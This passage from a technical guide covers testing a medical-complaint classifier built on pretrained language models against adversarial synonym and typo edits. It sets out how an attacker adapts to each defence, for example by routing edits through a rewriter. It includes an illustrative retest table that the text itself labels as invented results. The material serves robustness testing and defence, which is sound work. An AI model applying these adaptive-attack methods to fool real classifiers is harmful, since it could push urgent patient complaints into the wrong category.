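6. Check that the attacks still work. With no similarity threshold, a search should flip nearly every answer, and allowing more queries should never reduce the number of flips. The defended model should also still change its answer when "tantrum" replaces "fit".
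7. Have staff review flips from both models, and report all three measures, with as many complaints and training runs as in the original comparison.

The fifth step depends on the defence:

| Defence | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Robust parent with a penalty | Crafts texts on the parent as well, and uses a search that needs no gradients |
| Training on shifted embeddings | Uses real edits that move the embeddings much further than $\varepsilon$, such as typos that split a word |
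| Several models or prompts | Searches for edits that lower the average score of all of them |
| Rewriter | Sends every candidate through the rewriter, and keeps edits that survive it and still lower the score |

The test in the last row is easy to get wrong. If the service attacks the classifier alone and then passes the altered texts through the rewriter, it tests only whether the rewriter can undo edits made by an attacker who didn't know about the rewriter.

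Suppose the service trains its classifier on synonyms and the defended model labels 162 of the 200 test complaints correctly, four fewer than before. A retest might look like this, with invented results and only valid flips counted:

| Attack | Undefended, 166 correct | Defended, 162 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that fooled the undefended model, used again | 80 (48%) | 24 (15%) |
| New search, substitutes used in training | 80 (48%) | 50 (31%) |
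| New search, substitutes kept out of training | 76 (46%) | 62 (38%) |
| Searched typos | 70 (42%) | 66 (41%) |
| Any of these | 110 (66%) | 98 (60%) |

The defence cuts the attack success rate by 33 points on the old texts, but by 6 points against an adversary who can use all of the attacks. Accuracy under the combined attack rises from 28% to 32%, while clean accuracy falls from 83% to 81%.

### A remedy for 600 labelled complaints

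The service should first try other parent models, because this takes no extra labels. It can fine-tune three or four pretrained models on the complaints, with and without the reviews, and attack each version. *destroR*'s results suggest that this could make more difference than any choice of adversarial training texts. If leaving out the reviews gives the best accuracy under attack, the simplest remedy is to use the model trained directly on the complaints.

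If the best of these models is still too easy to fool, the most practical next step is to train it on edited text. The service already has a list of substitutes that fit the medical senses, and software can generate the typos. At each step, the service can train the model on whichever permitted version of a complaint raises the loss most, as SDBN-h does with characters. Training on shifted embeddings alone is a weaker choice, since it did almost nothing against typos and added only about half a point on a two-class task.

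A rewriter makes more sense if the service can't retrain its classifier, for example because it rents one from a supplier. The adversarially trained review model is more experimental. The image results support using it when target labels are scarce, but the service would be among the first to try it on text.

Based on the retest figures, the defended model gives more correct answers than the undefended model only if attackers alter more than a third of incoming complaints, far more than most health services would expect. But this comparison gives all errors equal weight. If a claims firm gets a routine complaint moved up the queue, staff lose some time, whereas a missed urgent complaint could lead to a patient's death. The service should therefore count the two kinds of error separately, and may reasonably accept lower accuracy on unaltered complaints if the defended model misses fewer urgent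 ones.
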